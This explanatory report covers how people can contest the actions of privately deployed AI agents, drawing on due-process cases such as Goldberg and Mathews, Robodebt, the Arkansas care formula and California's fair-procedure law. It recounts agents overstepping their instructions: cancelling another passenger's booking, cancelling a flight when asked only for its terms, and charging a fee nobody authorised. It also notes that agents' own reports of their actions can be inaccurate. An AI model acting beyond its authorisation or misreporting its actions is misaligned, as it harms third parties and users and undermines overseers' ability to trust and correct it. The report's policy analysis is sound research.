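# Appeal, human review and pause controls for privately deployed AI agents

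## AI agents and what it means to contest their actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over several steps and change things outside itself. A chatbot can tell a traveller what a ticket costs, while an agent can also buy or cancel the ticket. Companies run agents that issue refunds, screen job applicants, edit software and spend money, and individuals use them for errands. Some businesses already refuse to deal with them. In November 2026, United Airlines banned outside AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

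People harmed by an automated government decision can often invoke due process, the legal duty to give notice, reasons and a hearing. Someone harmed by a private company's agent may have no dealings with that company. Whether due process protections can extend to private agents depends first on what that person would be contesting, and with whom.

### The model and the harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Because it has no continuing exchange with the outside world, *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) does not count it as an agent until other software adds at least memory that carries over between calls and tools that act on something. The software sends the model a prompt, the model proposes an action, and the software executes the action and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

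Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that the documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, likewise calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent's memory is stored, when checks run and when execution may stop. Some engineers use the word only for managing prompts and context. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses it for the whole layer in which a company sets permissions, keeps logs, hands cases to people and repairs mistakes, and that wider sense is the useful one for questions of appeal and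 control.

If a model produces an instruction to cancel an airline reservation, nothing happens to the reservation until the harness sends the instruction to the airline's system with credentials that the system accepts. The harness can also refuse the instruction, hold it until a person approves it, or log it. A company can change all of these settings without changing the model. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a less capable model in a well-bounded harness may therefore be more accountable than a very capable one with broad permissions, but they did not test this.

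The harness also matters for evidence. A model's report of its actions can differ from what the outside system shows, so *What makes a harness a harness* recommends checking that system's actual state with ordinary code. An action record stores who authorised an action, what the agent did, on what evidence and with what result. It is of little use in a dispute if it consists of the model's own summary.

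### Four roles around one action

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the company that runs the agent in its own business and is responsible for its use. The instructing user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. An affected party is anyone whose interests the agent's action affects, whether or not they instructed the agent.

One person or company can hold several roles. A start-up that builds a personal assistant and runs it for its own customers is both developer and deployer. Someone who asks a shop's service agent for a refund instructs the agent and is affected by the result, although the agent also follows the shop's policy. When the developer and deployer are separate firms, it can be unclear which is responsible for a fault. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a model provider that documents its safeguards while the deployer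 gives the agent credentials that are far too broad.

The roles are most clearly separate when an agent's action affects someone who never instructed it. For example, a company runs an AI agent that arranges travel for its clients. A client asks the agent to cut the cost of a trip, and the agent cancels another passenger's booking. That passenger learns of the cancellation only afterwards.

Unlike the passenger, the client chose to use the agent, can see its interface and may have clicked to confirm the change. The deployer can hold a complete technical log of the event while, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. The client's consent does not justify the change either, because the client cannot agree to give up a seat on the passenger's behalf.

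*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of cases in which people challenged AI systems, finds that affected individuals usually start the challenge when the harm is tangible and the victims are identifiable. Public-interest groups support them, or act on behalf of whole populations when the harm is diffuse or hard to attribute to anyone in particular. A complaints route open only to the deployer's account holders would exclude the passenger and any group that wanted to help her.

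### Why an action differs from a decision

Most writing on how people can challenge AI concerns decisions, such as a bank refusing a loan after a model scores the application. The refusal determines the applicant's status, and the bank can withdraw it. An action changes something outside the system: a seat goes back on sale, a message reaches its recipient, or new data replaces the old in a shared file. A decision often takes effect some time after the model's output, so the institution can send a letter and the person can object. An agent can remove that delay. It can select a booking and cancel it in the same cycle, and people might not hear of it until the effects arrive.

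Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays a post on X by a user of Instinct, a personal assistant that people text and connect to their credit cards. He wrote that he had asked for a flight's cancellation terms, and that the assistant cancelled the flight before showing him what that would cost. The article also mentions a man in Los Angeles who paid a $200 fee over a restaurant reservation he had not authorised. Both accounts come from users' own posts, reported by a small outlet, so they illustrate a type of failure but don't show how common it is.

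Those two people at least knew they had an agent. Elliott (2026) reports in *Since when does an airline change your itinerary without asking?* that American Airlines passengers have complained about an automated system that rebooks them without asking. The airline had been running the system for three years. Whether the system contains a language model makes little difference to a traveller whose itinerary it changed without instruction.

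Overturning an agent's decision may not reverse the effects of what it has already done. If an agent wrongly cancels a passenger's reservation and the airline resells her seat, a successful appeal does not get the seat back. Shi and DiFranzo note that a mistaken change to a shopping cart needs only an undo, while a non-refundable ticket or a cancelled reservation may call for compensation. Engineers call these remedies rollback, which restores the earlier state of whatever the agent changed, and compensating action, a new action that repairs an effect that cannot be undone. A person who wins an appeal needs one or the other, and which one is available depends on what the agent did and how long ago.

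The line between decision and action is not always clear. An agent makes a decision when it ranks a job applicant too low for an interview, and it acts when it emails the rejection and closes the file. Omissions are harder to classify. If an agent should have issued a refund and did not, the customer has lost money, but the log may contain no tool call. It makes sense to treat the omission as a decision, and to let people contest decisions and actions by the same route, because customers cannot be expected to know which has occurred.

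### A broad definition and a narrow one

Researchers use "contestability" to mean quite different things. The design researchers Alfrink and colleagues define it broadly, as a system's openness to human intervention throughout its life, within a procedural relationship between the people it affects and the people who control it. This definition covers safeguards in the design, an operator's power to override the system during use, and an appeal afterwards.

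Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability much more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about them "be revoked". Their definition covers one past decision about one individual, whom they assume to be a layperson, though experts may help. For simplicity, they also assume that no human made the final decision. They use "revoked" as shorthand for several remedies, including review, correction, reconsideration and rerunning the procedure.

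Information can help a person contest a decision without explaining it. For example, telling an applicant that the model was very uncertain about her helps her argue that the result should not stand. The information also doesn't have to concern the model's inner workings, because the mistake may lie elsewhere, such as in an outdated file.

Huang and Grote narrow the term because different purposes call for different information. They use "justification" for the question of whether a company should use a model at all. Experts answer that question with test results and monitoring, and the developers and the institution using the model carry the burden of proof. When a person contests a single decision about her, she carries the burden of finding the error. If one word covered both, a company could answer her complaint with statistics about other people's cases.

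Agents still strengthen one argument for the broad definition, which is that an appeal made after an irreversible action comes too late to prevent the loss. The narrow definition also leaves out two things that matter more with agents. First, it assumes a person who has received an unfavourable decision and so presumably knows of it, whereas the passenger may know nothing until she reaches the airport. Second, it makes contestability a matter of information, but a person with perfect evidence cannot contest a decision if there is nobody to send it to. Huang and Grote allow for this by saying that the information serves only "as a basis" for the demand, with suitable legal arrangements in the background. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes those arrangements part of the test itself, and applies it to private actors as well as public agencies. The person must be able to see how to challenge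 the outcome, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms.

For AI agents, the most workable definition of contestability is the ability of an affected party to challenge a past decision or action and have it reconsidered by someone able to change it. This excludes controls that work beforehand, such as narrow permissions or a stop button. A deployer could have excellent versions of all of them and still give an affected person no way to appeal.

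### Two standards of evidence

Huang and Grote distinguish two thresholds for the evidence a person must show when contesting an outcome. Evidence meets the triggering standard when it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard when it is enough to reverse the original outcome. They include the triggering standard in their definition of contestability but leave its exact level to the practice or legal system in question.

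One of their examples is Aisha, whose bank's automated system refuses her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The figure is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or old data. Suppose the bank tells her that it would have approved the loan if her ratio were below a certain level, and she can work out that it already is. She has then shown a serious possibility of error and the bank should look again, although a new run with the correct figure might still end in refusal on other grounds, so she hasn't yet shown that she should get the mortgage. Huang and Grote add that it would have been easier to catch the mistake by letting Aisha check the bank's record of her in the first place.

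Kyle Behm's case is harder. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers rejected him after automated personality tests. If a better score would have got him an interview, the test is the thing to examine. To win, he would still have to show that his illness lowered his score and had little bearing on how he would do the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second claim. Another applicant with the same score might have no such reports, so knowing that a better score would have led to an interview can help one person's case much more than another's.

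The gap between the standard for triggering a review and the standard for overturning a decision matters even more with an agent, because the deployer holds most of the evidence. The passenger can show that she had a booking, that it is gone and that she did not ask for the cancellation, which ought to be enough to trigger a review. To overturn the cancellation, a reviewer needs to know who authorised the agent, for which bookings, and what it relied on, and that information is in the deployer's logs. If the company applied the higher standard before agreeing to a review, she would have to prove her case from records she cannot see. Huang and Grote describe the relationship as adversarial and warn that an institution may have reason to hide its errors. However, a low threshold for review means staff will spend time on unfounded complaints.

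### Explainability, oversight, accountability and recourse

Explainability concerns how a system reached its result. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) use a loan refusal to show why this is not enough for contestability. The bank explains that its system took the applicant's age into account. This helps the applicant understand the refusal, but does not make it acceptable under anti-discrimination law. The bank would have to show that it used age in a way its policy permits, for example to check that the applicant is a legal adult and that the loan will end before retirement. Dignum and colleagues call this a justification of the decision, while Huang and Grote use "justification" only for the use of the model as a whole. An explanation can help someone challenge a decision, but the passenger can say "I never asked for this" without knowing how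 the model reasoned.

Oversight is the power of people on the deployer's side, or of the instructing user, to watch an agent and step in. It works mostly before or during the action. A client who clicks to approve a cancellation is exercising oversight, but this does nothing for the passenger. It may do little for the client either. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a person in the loop is no real control if they see the wrong evidence or step in after the change has gone through.

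Accountability is the widest of these ideas. Dignum and colleagues and Shi and DiFranzo both treat an actor as accountable when it must answer to a forum, a body that can question it and pass judgment. Shi and DiFranzo add that the forum must be able to require a correction or some other consequence. A regulator can hold a deployer to account without any individual complaint. Contestability lets an individual start that process over her own case. Logs can serve as evidence for the forum but do not replace it.

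The term "recourse" causes the most confusion, because in ordinary speech it means any source of help or remedy. In machine learning it means changing one's own position to get a better result next time. For example, a company tells a rejected job applicant that one more internship would have got her to the interview stage, and she finds one. This assumes that the rejection was sound. Huang and Grote illustrate how recourse differs from contesting a decision with the example of Kenji, an applicant who would have got the job with one more year of experience and would also have got it if he were white. Kenji can plan around the missing year, but the role of race gives him a ground for complaint, even if the company's software picked the missing year as the smallest change that would alter the outcome. The facts that help a person contest a decision tend to be ones she cannot change, such as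 age or race, so a company that gives only advice for next time may leave out the facts she needs. For the passenger, recourse in the technical sense is close to meaningless, because she did nothing that she could do better next time.

### An audit of 63 public artifacts

Shi and DiFranzo of Lehigh University examined how much an outsider can find out about whether agents come with any of this. They reviewed 63 public artifacts from 2020 onward: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They used what they call an action path, which traces one consequential act through seven stages, from permission to contestation. For each function, they recorded whether an artifact described it clearly, described it partially, left it unclear or showed that it was missing.

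| Stage | What a reader should be able to find out | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, over which people and resources | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Action | Which tool call or change carried the consequence | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Trace | What evidence links the request to the effect | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint | Where someone could still have stopped it | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
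| Validation | Who or what checked it, on independent evidence | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | What the deployer can undo or repair, and how fast | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestation | Who may challenge it, who reviews, what remedy follows | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Their counts for limits on the agent's authority are in the permission row, and their counts for access to tools are in the action row. In the checkpoint, validation and recovery rows, they judged the function not applicable to one artifact.

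These artifacts usually make clear what an agent can do and what traces it leaves, but it is much harder to find what happens when the agent does the wrong thing. Tool access was clear in 40 artifacts and traces in 37, while checkpoints were clear in 6, recovery in 2 and contestability in 1. That one was the general design framework by Alfrink and colleagues, not an agent. Writers did notice that agents affect other people, since effects on third parties were clear in 30 artifacts, but they rarely described a procedure for those people.

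The coding rules were strict, which explains the large "partial" column. A promise of a human in the loop counted as a clear checkpoint only if the artifact specified which actions it covered and paused the agent before they took effect. Retrying a failed task counted as reliability, not recovery. A feedback form without a documented review behind it did not count as clear contestability. Adding the partial cases to the clear ones raises contestability to 29 of 63, against 55 for tool access and 60 for traces. This narrows the gap considerably, but contestability still ranks last of the seven stages.

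Shi and DiFranzo argue that the stages must connect for the same action, and a list of features can hide gaps between them. For example, a software team can restore its files to yesterday's version while a message the agent sent remains in a customer's inbox. A company can also have an appeals policy that a complainant can't use because she has no identifier for the action she wants to contest.

The audit has serious limits, most of which Shi and DiFranzo state themselves. They chose artifacts that describe in detail how agents run, so the sample does not represent agents in general. One person did the primary coding, with no second coder to measure agreement. As a rough check, they searched the texts for relevant vocabulary. Terms for tools and traces appeared at an average rate of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for terms such as rollback and appeal. The pattern also held when they separated the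 research papers from the other sources. These checks make it less likely that one coder's judgment produced the result, but they do not test whether any of the controls work.

The audit's biggest limit is that it covers only publicly visible material. A paper that introduces a new test for coding agents has no particular reason to describe a complaints process. If a deployer does offer an appeal, the details are probably in its terms of service or support procedures, few of which are in the sample. One in 63 is therefore not an estimate of how many deployers let people challenge what their agents do. To find that out, Shi and DiFranzo propose interviews and complaint audits with people who never delegated anything to an agent, to see whether they receive notice, can find the company responsible and can get a correction.

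## What due process requires when governments automate decisions

Procedural due process is the rules a government must follow when it takes away something the law protects, such as a person's liberty, property or welfare benefits. In the United States, these rules come from the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which bind governments but, with few exceptions, not companies. Congress can cut disability benefits for everyone, but an agency that stops one person's payments must give that person some procedure. That procedure usually includes notice, reasons, a chance to be heard, a neutral decision-maker, a record and review. Courts developed these requirements for caseworkers with paper files, and agencies have since had to apply them to software.

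### A hearing before benefits stop

In the late 1960s, a New York City caseworker who doubted that a welfare recipient still qualified would discuss it with her and then recommend ending her aid. If a supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the decision. She could send a written statement but could not appear in person or question witnesses. The city offered a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

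In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government must offer a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare benefits. The majority reasoned that a recipient has nothing else to live on, so a wrongful cut-off leaves her without money for food or rent while she waits, and having to search for both makes it harder to fight the decision. The majority accepted the city's letter as adequate notice, but objected that recipients could argue their case only in writing, which many could not do well, or through the caseworker who had gathered the facts against them.

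| Element | What *Goldberg* required | How automation can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning before payments stop | Software flags a case and stops payment in the same run |
| Reasons | The factual and legal grounds | A form letter gives the result without the data or the rule |
| Chance to be heard | Oral evidence and argument, questions to adverse witnesses, a lawyer if the person hires one | The evidence is a score or a data match that nobody at the hearing can explain |
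| Neutral decision-maker | An official who took no part in the original determination | The reviewer reruns the same software or defers to it |
| Record | A decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with that evidence identified | The agency has overwritten the data or updated the program |
| Review | Nothing new, since existing law already offered a full hearing afterwards and then the courts | A fault that affects thousands of people comes up one case at a time |

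The hearing does not have to resemble a trial. The government does not have to supply a lawyer, and the official can give brief reasons instead of a full opinion. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people who had never qualified, with little hope of getting the money back. He also complained that the majority had weighed the interests in this case without indicating how it would decide the next one.

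### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The next major benefits case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, had the opposite outcome. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces the Supreme Court's opinion. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency collected a questionnaire from him and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then told him by letter that it thought his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a hearing afterward, but he sued, claiming a right to one before his benefits stopped.

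The Court said that the procedure a government owes depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk of a wrong result under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost on these factors. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected most recipients to have other support. The decision was usually based on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, and recipients could see their whole file and respond to it before the payments stopped. The Court acknowledged that someone who appealed would wait more than a year for a hearing and decision, but it did not think this changed the outcome.

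Although the Court did not write its test as a formula, an inequality captures the core of it. The government owes a safeguard when

V × (e₀ − e₁) > C

where V is the harm that a wrong decision does to the person, e₀ is the probability of error under the existing procedure, e₁ is the probability of error with the safeguard, and C is the safeguard's cost per case. V is not the amount of the benefit. Eldridge would have received full back pay if he had won, so his interest was in having the money while he waited.

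Suppose a state's software ends welfare payments, and 10% of the terminations are wrong. A short hearing beforehand would reduce the errors to 4%. It would cost $250 per case, made up of $150 for staff time and an average of $100 in payments to ineligible people that the state cannot recover. For a recipient with no other income, a wrongful interruption causes $6,000 of harm through eviction, debt and missed medicine. The hearing is worth $6,000 × 0.06 = $360, which is more than it costs, so the state owes it. For a recipient whose spouse works, the harm is $2,000 and the hearing is worth $120, so the state does not owe it. The hearing's value equals its cost when the harm is about $4,170.

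A cheaper safeguard can be worth its cost even when a hearing is not. Suppose the state sends everyone a letter that shows the income figure it used and explains how to correct it. The letter costs $5 and reduces the error rate from 10% to 8%, which is worth $40 even to the second recipient. Much of the practical case for notice and reasons rests on this kind of calculation, because both cost little once an agency has built them into its software.

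### What the formula leaves out

The inequality requires an error rate, which may be unknown. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often the agency's decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions. If the true error rate in the example were 3.3%, even a perfect hearing would be worth only $198 to the poorer recipient, less than it costs. At 58.6%, it would be worth $3,516. The Court treated such figures as relevant but not controlling, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence then in the file. Reversal figures can also undercount errors, because some people give up without appealing.

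The Court also said that the risk of error in the general run of cases should shape the rules, "not the rare exceptions". Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge himself had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession after his benefits stopped.

The formula also cannot measure some values. If a hearing would not change the result, e₀ equals e₁ and the formula gives the hearing no value. But a person can reasonably want someone to hear her before the state cuts off her income, even if she turns out to be ineligible. The *Goldberg* majority connected uninterrupted welfare with the dignity and well-being of everyone in the country, and with preventing a widespread sense of unjustified frustration. People may also accept a government's decisions more readily if it hears them out. In *Mathews*, the Court left room for these values by saying that financial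 cost alone does not control the outcome. The inequality is therefore a better guide to which safeguards are clearly worth having than to which ones an agency may drop.

### When programmers write the rules

Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation had undermined an assumption behind both cases. American administrative law separates rulemaking, in which an agency sets a general policy after public notice and comment, from adjudication, in which it applies the policy to one person. A programmer who translates a benefits policy into code can change the policy without meaning to, and the software applies the changed version to everyone. The public has had no chance to comment on the change, and an individual hearing is unlikely to uncover it. Citron's main example was Colorado, where programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into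 the state's benefits system.

She proposed that agencies keep audit trails showing which rules and facts produced each decision, test their software, and open its code to inspection. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail whenever they relied on an automated decision, because people tend to trust a computer's answer. She advised against automating decisions that call for discretion.

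Citron also thought that courts could misapply the *Mathews* test to software if they considered one claimant at a time. In the example above, suppose an audit of the code costs $200,000 and lowers the error rate by two percentage points. No single claimant's interest could justify that cost. But if the state terminates benefits for 20,000 people, the audit costs $10 per person and is worth at least $40 to each.

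### Robodebt and the Arkansas home-care formula

From 2015, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held one figure for the year. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what recipients had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and then claimed benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging would give her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If she could not disprove this with old payslips, the government could treat the average as proof of a debt.

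Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021, said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that. The most important missing safeguard was a requirement that the government prove each debt with evidence of the person's actual earnings.

Robodebt also had an appeal route, but it did not stop the scheme. In 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not cite the ruling. The government went on relying on averaging until November 2019. Appeals can correct individual debts while leaving the faulty rule in place, unless someone has a duty to look for patterns across appeals.

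Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state replaced their judgment with a formula that sorted people into categories using answers to an assessment. Colin Lecher of The Verge reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) that the formula cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. In 2018 a state court ordered Arkansas to stop using the method because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change.

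Dobbs received neither advance notice nor a usable explanation. She could see that her hours had fallen, but without the formula she could not show which answer had moved her to a lower category or that the software had miscoded her condition. Back pay, to which the Court gave some weight in *Mathews*, would do little for her because nobody can now provide the help she needed last month.

### The 2024 workshop on contestability

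In January 2024, researchers brought together officials, technology companies, academics and advocates to discuss how people could challenge automated government decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* describes one participant with severe physical disabilities who had struggled to contest the decisions of Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessments. The organisers published 17 recommendations in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024).

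They ask for two kinds of notice, and Arkansas met neither requirement. The public should hear about a system before an agency adopts it, while people can still object to the whole design. Each affected person should then learn that automation played a part in their case, how the agency reached its decision, and what they would have to show to contest it.

Other recommendations concern evidence. An agency should be able to reproduce a decision from the same inputs, which means keeping old versions of the software and its settings. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an agency that uses one would also need to keep the original output. Contractors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming that their methods are trade secrets.

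The legal standard must also override the software's version of it. If a law grants care on the basis of "medical necessity", a person must be able to prove it to the reviewer with facts the program does not consider. Otherwise, the reviewer could confirm the software's calculation without noticing that its formula departs from the law.

Landau and colleagues also recommend that agencies track how many people challenge a system and why, train the judges who hear appeals, and keep the option of abandoning a system that people cannot effectively contest. A count of challenges might have exposed Robodebt earlier. But a low count may mean only that appealing is hard. Landau and colleagues note that many people on low incomes can't afford a lawyer or take time off work to appeal. The organisers based the recommendations on earlier research and their own judgment after two days of discussion, and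 did not test them as a package.

### What US agencies must now provide

The current federal policy is the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It was still in force in late August 2026, when the government's personnel office issued advice on applying it to hiring, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

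The memorandum's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI is presumed to be high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about benefits or federal employment. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer human review and appeal, and let users and the public give feedback. They must stop using a system that does not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and limited pilots are exempt.

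Of the usual elements of due process, the policy covers review best and notice worst. People must have access to "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". The seven practices do not include telling a person that AI contributed to a decision against her or giving her the reasons. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a person cannot sue an agency merely for breaking it. She keeps any rights she has under the Constitution and the law governing her benefit.

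Its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would fall outside it, and the Arkansas formula might too. The difference between a learned model and a bad formula hardly matters to someone who has lost her benefits.

An agency could also follow federal records rules and still lack the AI output that a person later needs for an appeal. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the output is a record depends on factors such as whether an official relied on it in a decision. Even if an output is a record, agencies may be able to destroy some intermediate records once they have created the next one.

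Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted an update. Agencies report this information themselves, and a completed field does not show that anyone has appealed successfully.

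The personnel office's advice of August 2026 could narrow the policy further. Under the advice, AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The rationale is that the official's own review justifies the decision, so the AI's output is not a principal basis for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool's summaries and recommendations could still heavily influence who gets a job. His objection is strongest where the official sees only the AI's summary of an application or has only a few minutes for each one. The advice lets an agency drop testing, monitoring and the memorandum's appeal requirement on the assumption that reviewers will correct the AI's mistakes, though experiments are needed to show how often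 they do.

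## Whether the reasons for due process apply to private companies

Neither the Constitution nor the White House's AI policy requires an airline or a travel start-up to give anyone a hearing. The reasons behind those requirements could still apply to companies. The law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. The case for applying such a right to companies that run agents has four steps:

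1. Anyone who holds power over people's important interests owes them fair process if they cannot easily escape that power.
2. Some companies hold power of this kind.
3. A company that acts through an AI agent owes at least as much process as one that acts through employees. It may owe more, because agents work fast, at scale and in ways that are hard to question.
4. Notice, reasons, a chance to respond and independent review still work when a company provides them.

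If all four are true, powerful companies owe process to the people their agents affect.

### The state-action rule

In the United States, constitutional due process applies only to state action, meaning conduct by the government or conduct that courts attribute to it. They rarely do this with a company's conduct. After YouTube removed a man's videos, he argued that two members of Congress had turned the removals into state action by voicing concern about online misinformation. A federal court rejected this argument in March 2021, as YouTube's lawyers recount in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021).

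There is a good reason for the rule that constitutional due process binds governments and not private companies. A government can tax, fine and imprison people, and they cannot opt out. A company has liberties of its own, including some freedom to choose whom it deals with, and constitutional duties would limit those liberties.

But the rule determines only whom the Constitution binds. Legislatures and courts can impose procedural duties on companies in other ways, and did so long before AI. Under the common law (the rules that judges develop case by case), innkeepers and carriers had to serve travellers unless they had reasonable grounds to refuse. California's courts went further and required some private organisations to give people a fair procedure.

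### California's right of fair procedure

In 1896 the California Supreme Court held that a Swiss mutual aid society could expel a member only after giving him notice and a fair chance to defend himself. In the 1970s the court applied similar principles to associations of orthodontists that had rejected a dentist without hearing him, and to a hospital that had dismissed a trainee surgeon. It reasoned that such bodies have the power to decide whether a qualified person can use his licence.

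In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000), the California Supreme Court extended the principle to an insurance company by four votes to three. Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, was one of 16,000 participants on MetLife's lists of preferred doctors. In 1992 MetLife told him it was removing him. Their contract let either side leave "with or without cause" on 30 days' notice. When he pressed for a reason, MetLife cited his malpractice history, which all predated the contract. It did not respond to his request for a hearing. Potvin said that other insurers then dropped him and that he kept only a small fraction of his patients.

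The majority held that an insurer owes a doctor fair procedure only if it is so powerful that removing him significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in a particular area. The insurer must then make a rational decision and follow a fair procedure. The majority left the trial court to decide whether MetLife had that much power. But if the duty applied, MetLife could not use the "without cause" clause to escape it. This limit on the clause matters for AI agents because a company can write almost anything into its terms of service.

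Justice Janice Rogers Brown objected in dissent that textile workers and bank employees lose their jobs without a hearing, although their jobs matter to them as much as Potvin's income did to him. She thought the legislature should decide whether to require hearings, and it had recently failed to pass two bills giving doctors similar rights. She also expected insurers to have trouble predicting whether they were powerful enough to owe a hearing, so they would have to offer one to every doctor or give up cost-cutting rules like MetLife's.

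Brown's example of layoffs shows that American law does not fully accept the first step of the argument, because most employers have power over something important and can still dismiss people without a hearing. The California cases support a narrower duty for organisations that control access to a livelihood or a profession, and the California Supreme Court's *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023) applied that duty to private universities. The reasoning would fit a delivery platform whose agent closes drivers' accounts in a town with little other work, but not a shop whose agent refuses a refund.

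The California court has also said that a person who already has an important benefit may deserve more protection than someone applying for it. By that reasoning, an agent that cancels a booking should face stricter rules than an agent that declines to make one.

### Whether people can leave

Brown also argued that if MetLife dropped doctors whom patients wanted, it would lose business and have to relax its standard. A customer whose AI assistant makes mistakes can likewise switch to another. Jason Jia-Xi Wu, writing in a New York University law journal, describes a similar assumption behind American credit disclosure laws, that freer markets make consumers more autonomous. If that is right, the law mostly needs to make sure people can see what they are choosing.

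This is a good answer for many agents. Someone who loses $30 because a shop's agent wrongly refused a refund can complain and shop elsewhere, and the shop has little power over her.

Switching helps less when the person has no alternative at the time of the harm. Brown herself quoted an old account that said innkeepers had to take in travellers because, after dark, the next inn was miles away and there were robbers on the road. A passenger who finds at the airport that her seat has gone is in much the same position, even if a dozen airlines compete for her custom. Switching also fails if one company's decision spreads to others, as Potvin said happened to him.

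People who never chose a company cannot leave it. A credit bureau's customers, for example, are mainly lenders, and the people in its files cannot take their histories elsewhere. Congress responded by requiring private companies to follow certain procedures. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender, insurer or employer that turns someone down because of a credit report must give that person an adverse-action notice. The notice names the company that supplied the report and explains the person's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the person disputes an item, the reporting company must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it cannot verify. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the decision.

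Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, cites both laws as evidence that procedural duties for companies are not new. But the laws have gaps. A consumer can dispute an error in her file, but if she is refused for "insufficient credit history", she cannot test how the lender assessed that history.

Other kinds of power matter besides market power, as in the case of the passenger whose booking someone else's agent cancelled. The start-up running the agent may be tiny, but it had power over her because the airline's system accepted its credentials. She would probably lose under *Potvin*, because the majority asked how much control an insurer had over medical practice in an area. Her best argument is that she never agreed to let the company change her booking.

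### Contract and tort law after *Moffatt*

A company could accept all this and still argue that no new right is needed, because people who suffer a loss can already sue. Contract law enforces promises, and tort law compensates people for certain wrongs, such as carelessness, even without a contract. A Canadian case over a chatbot shows how much such a lawsuit can achieve.

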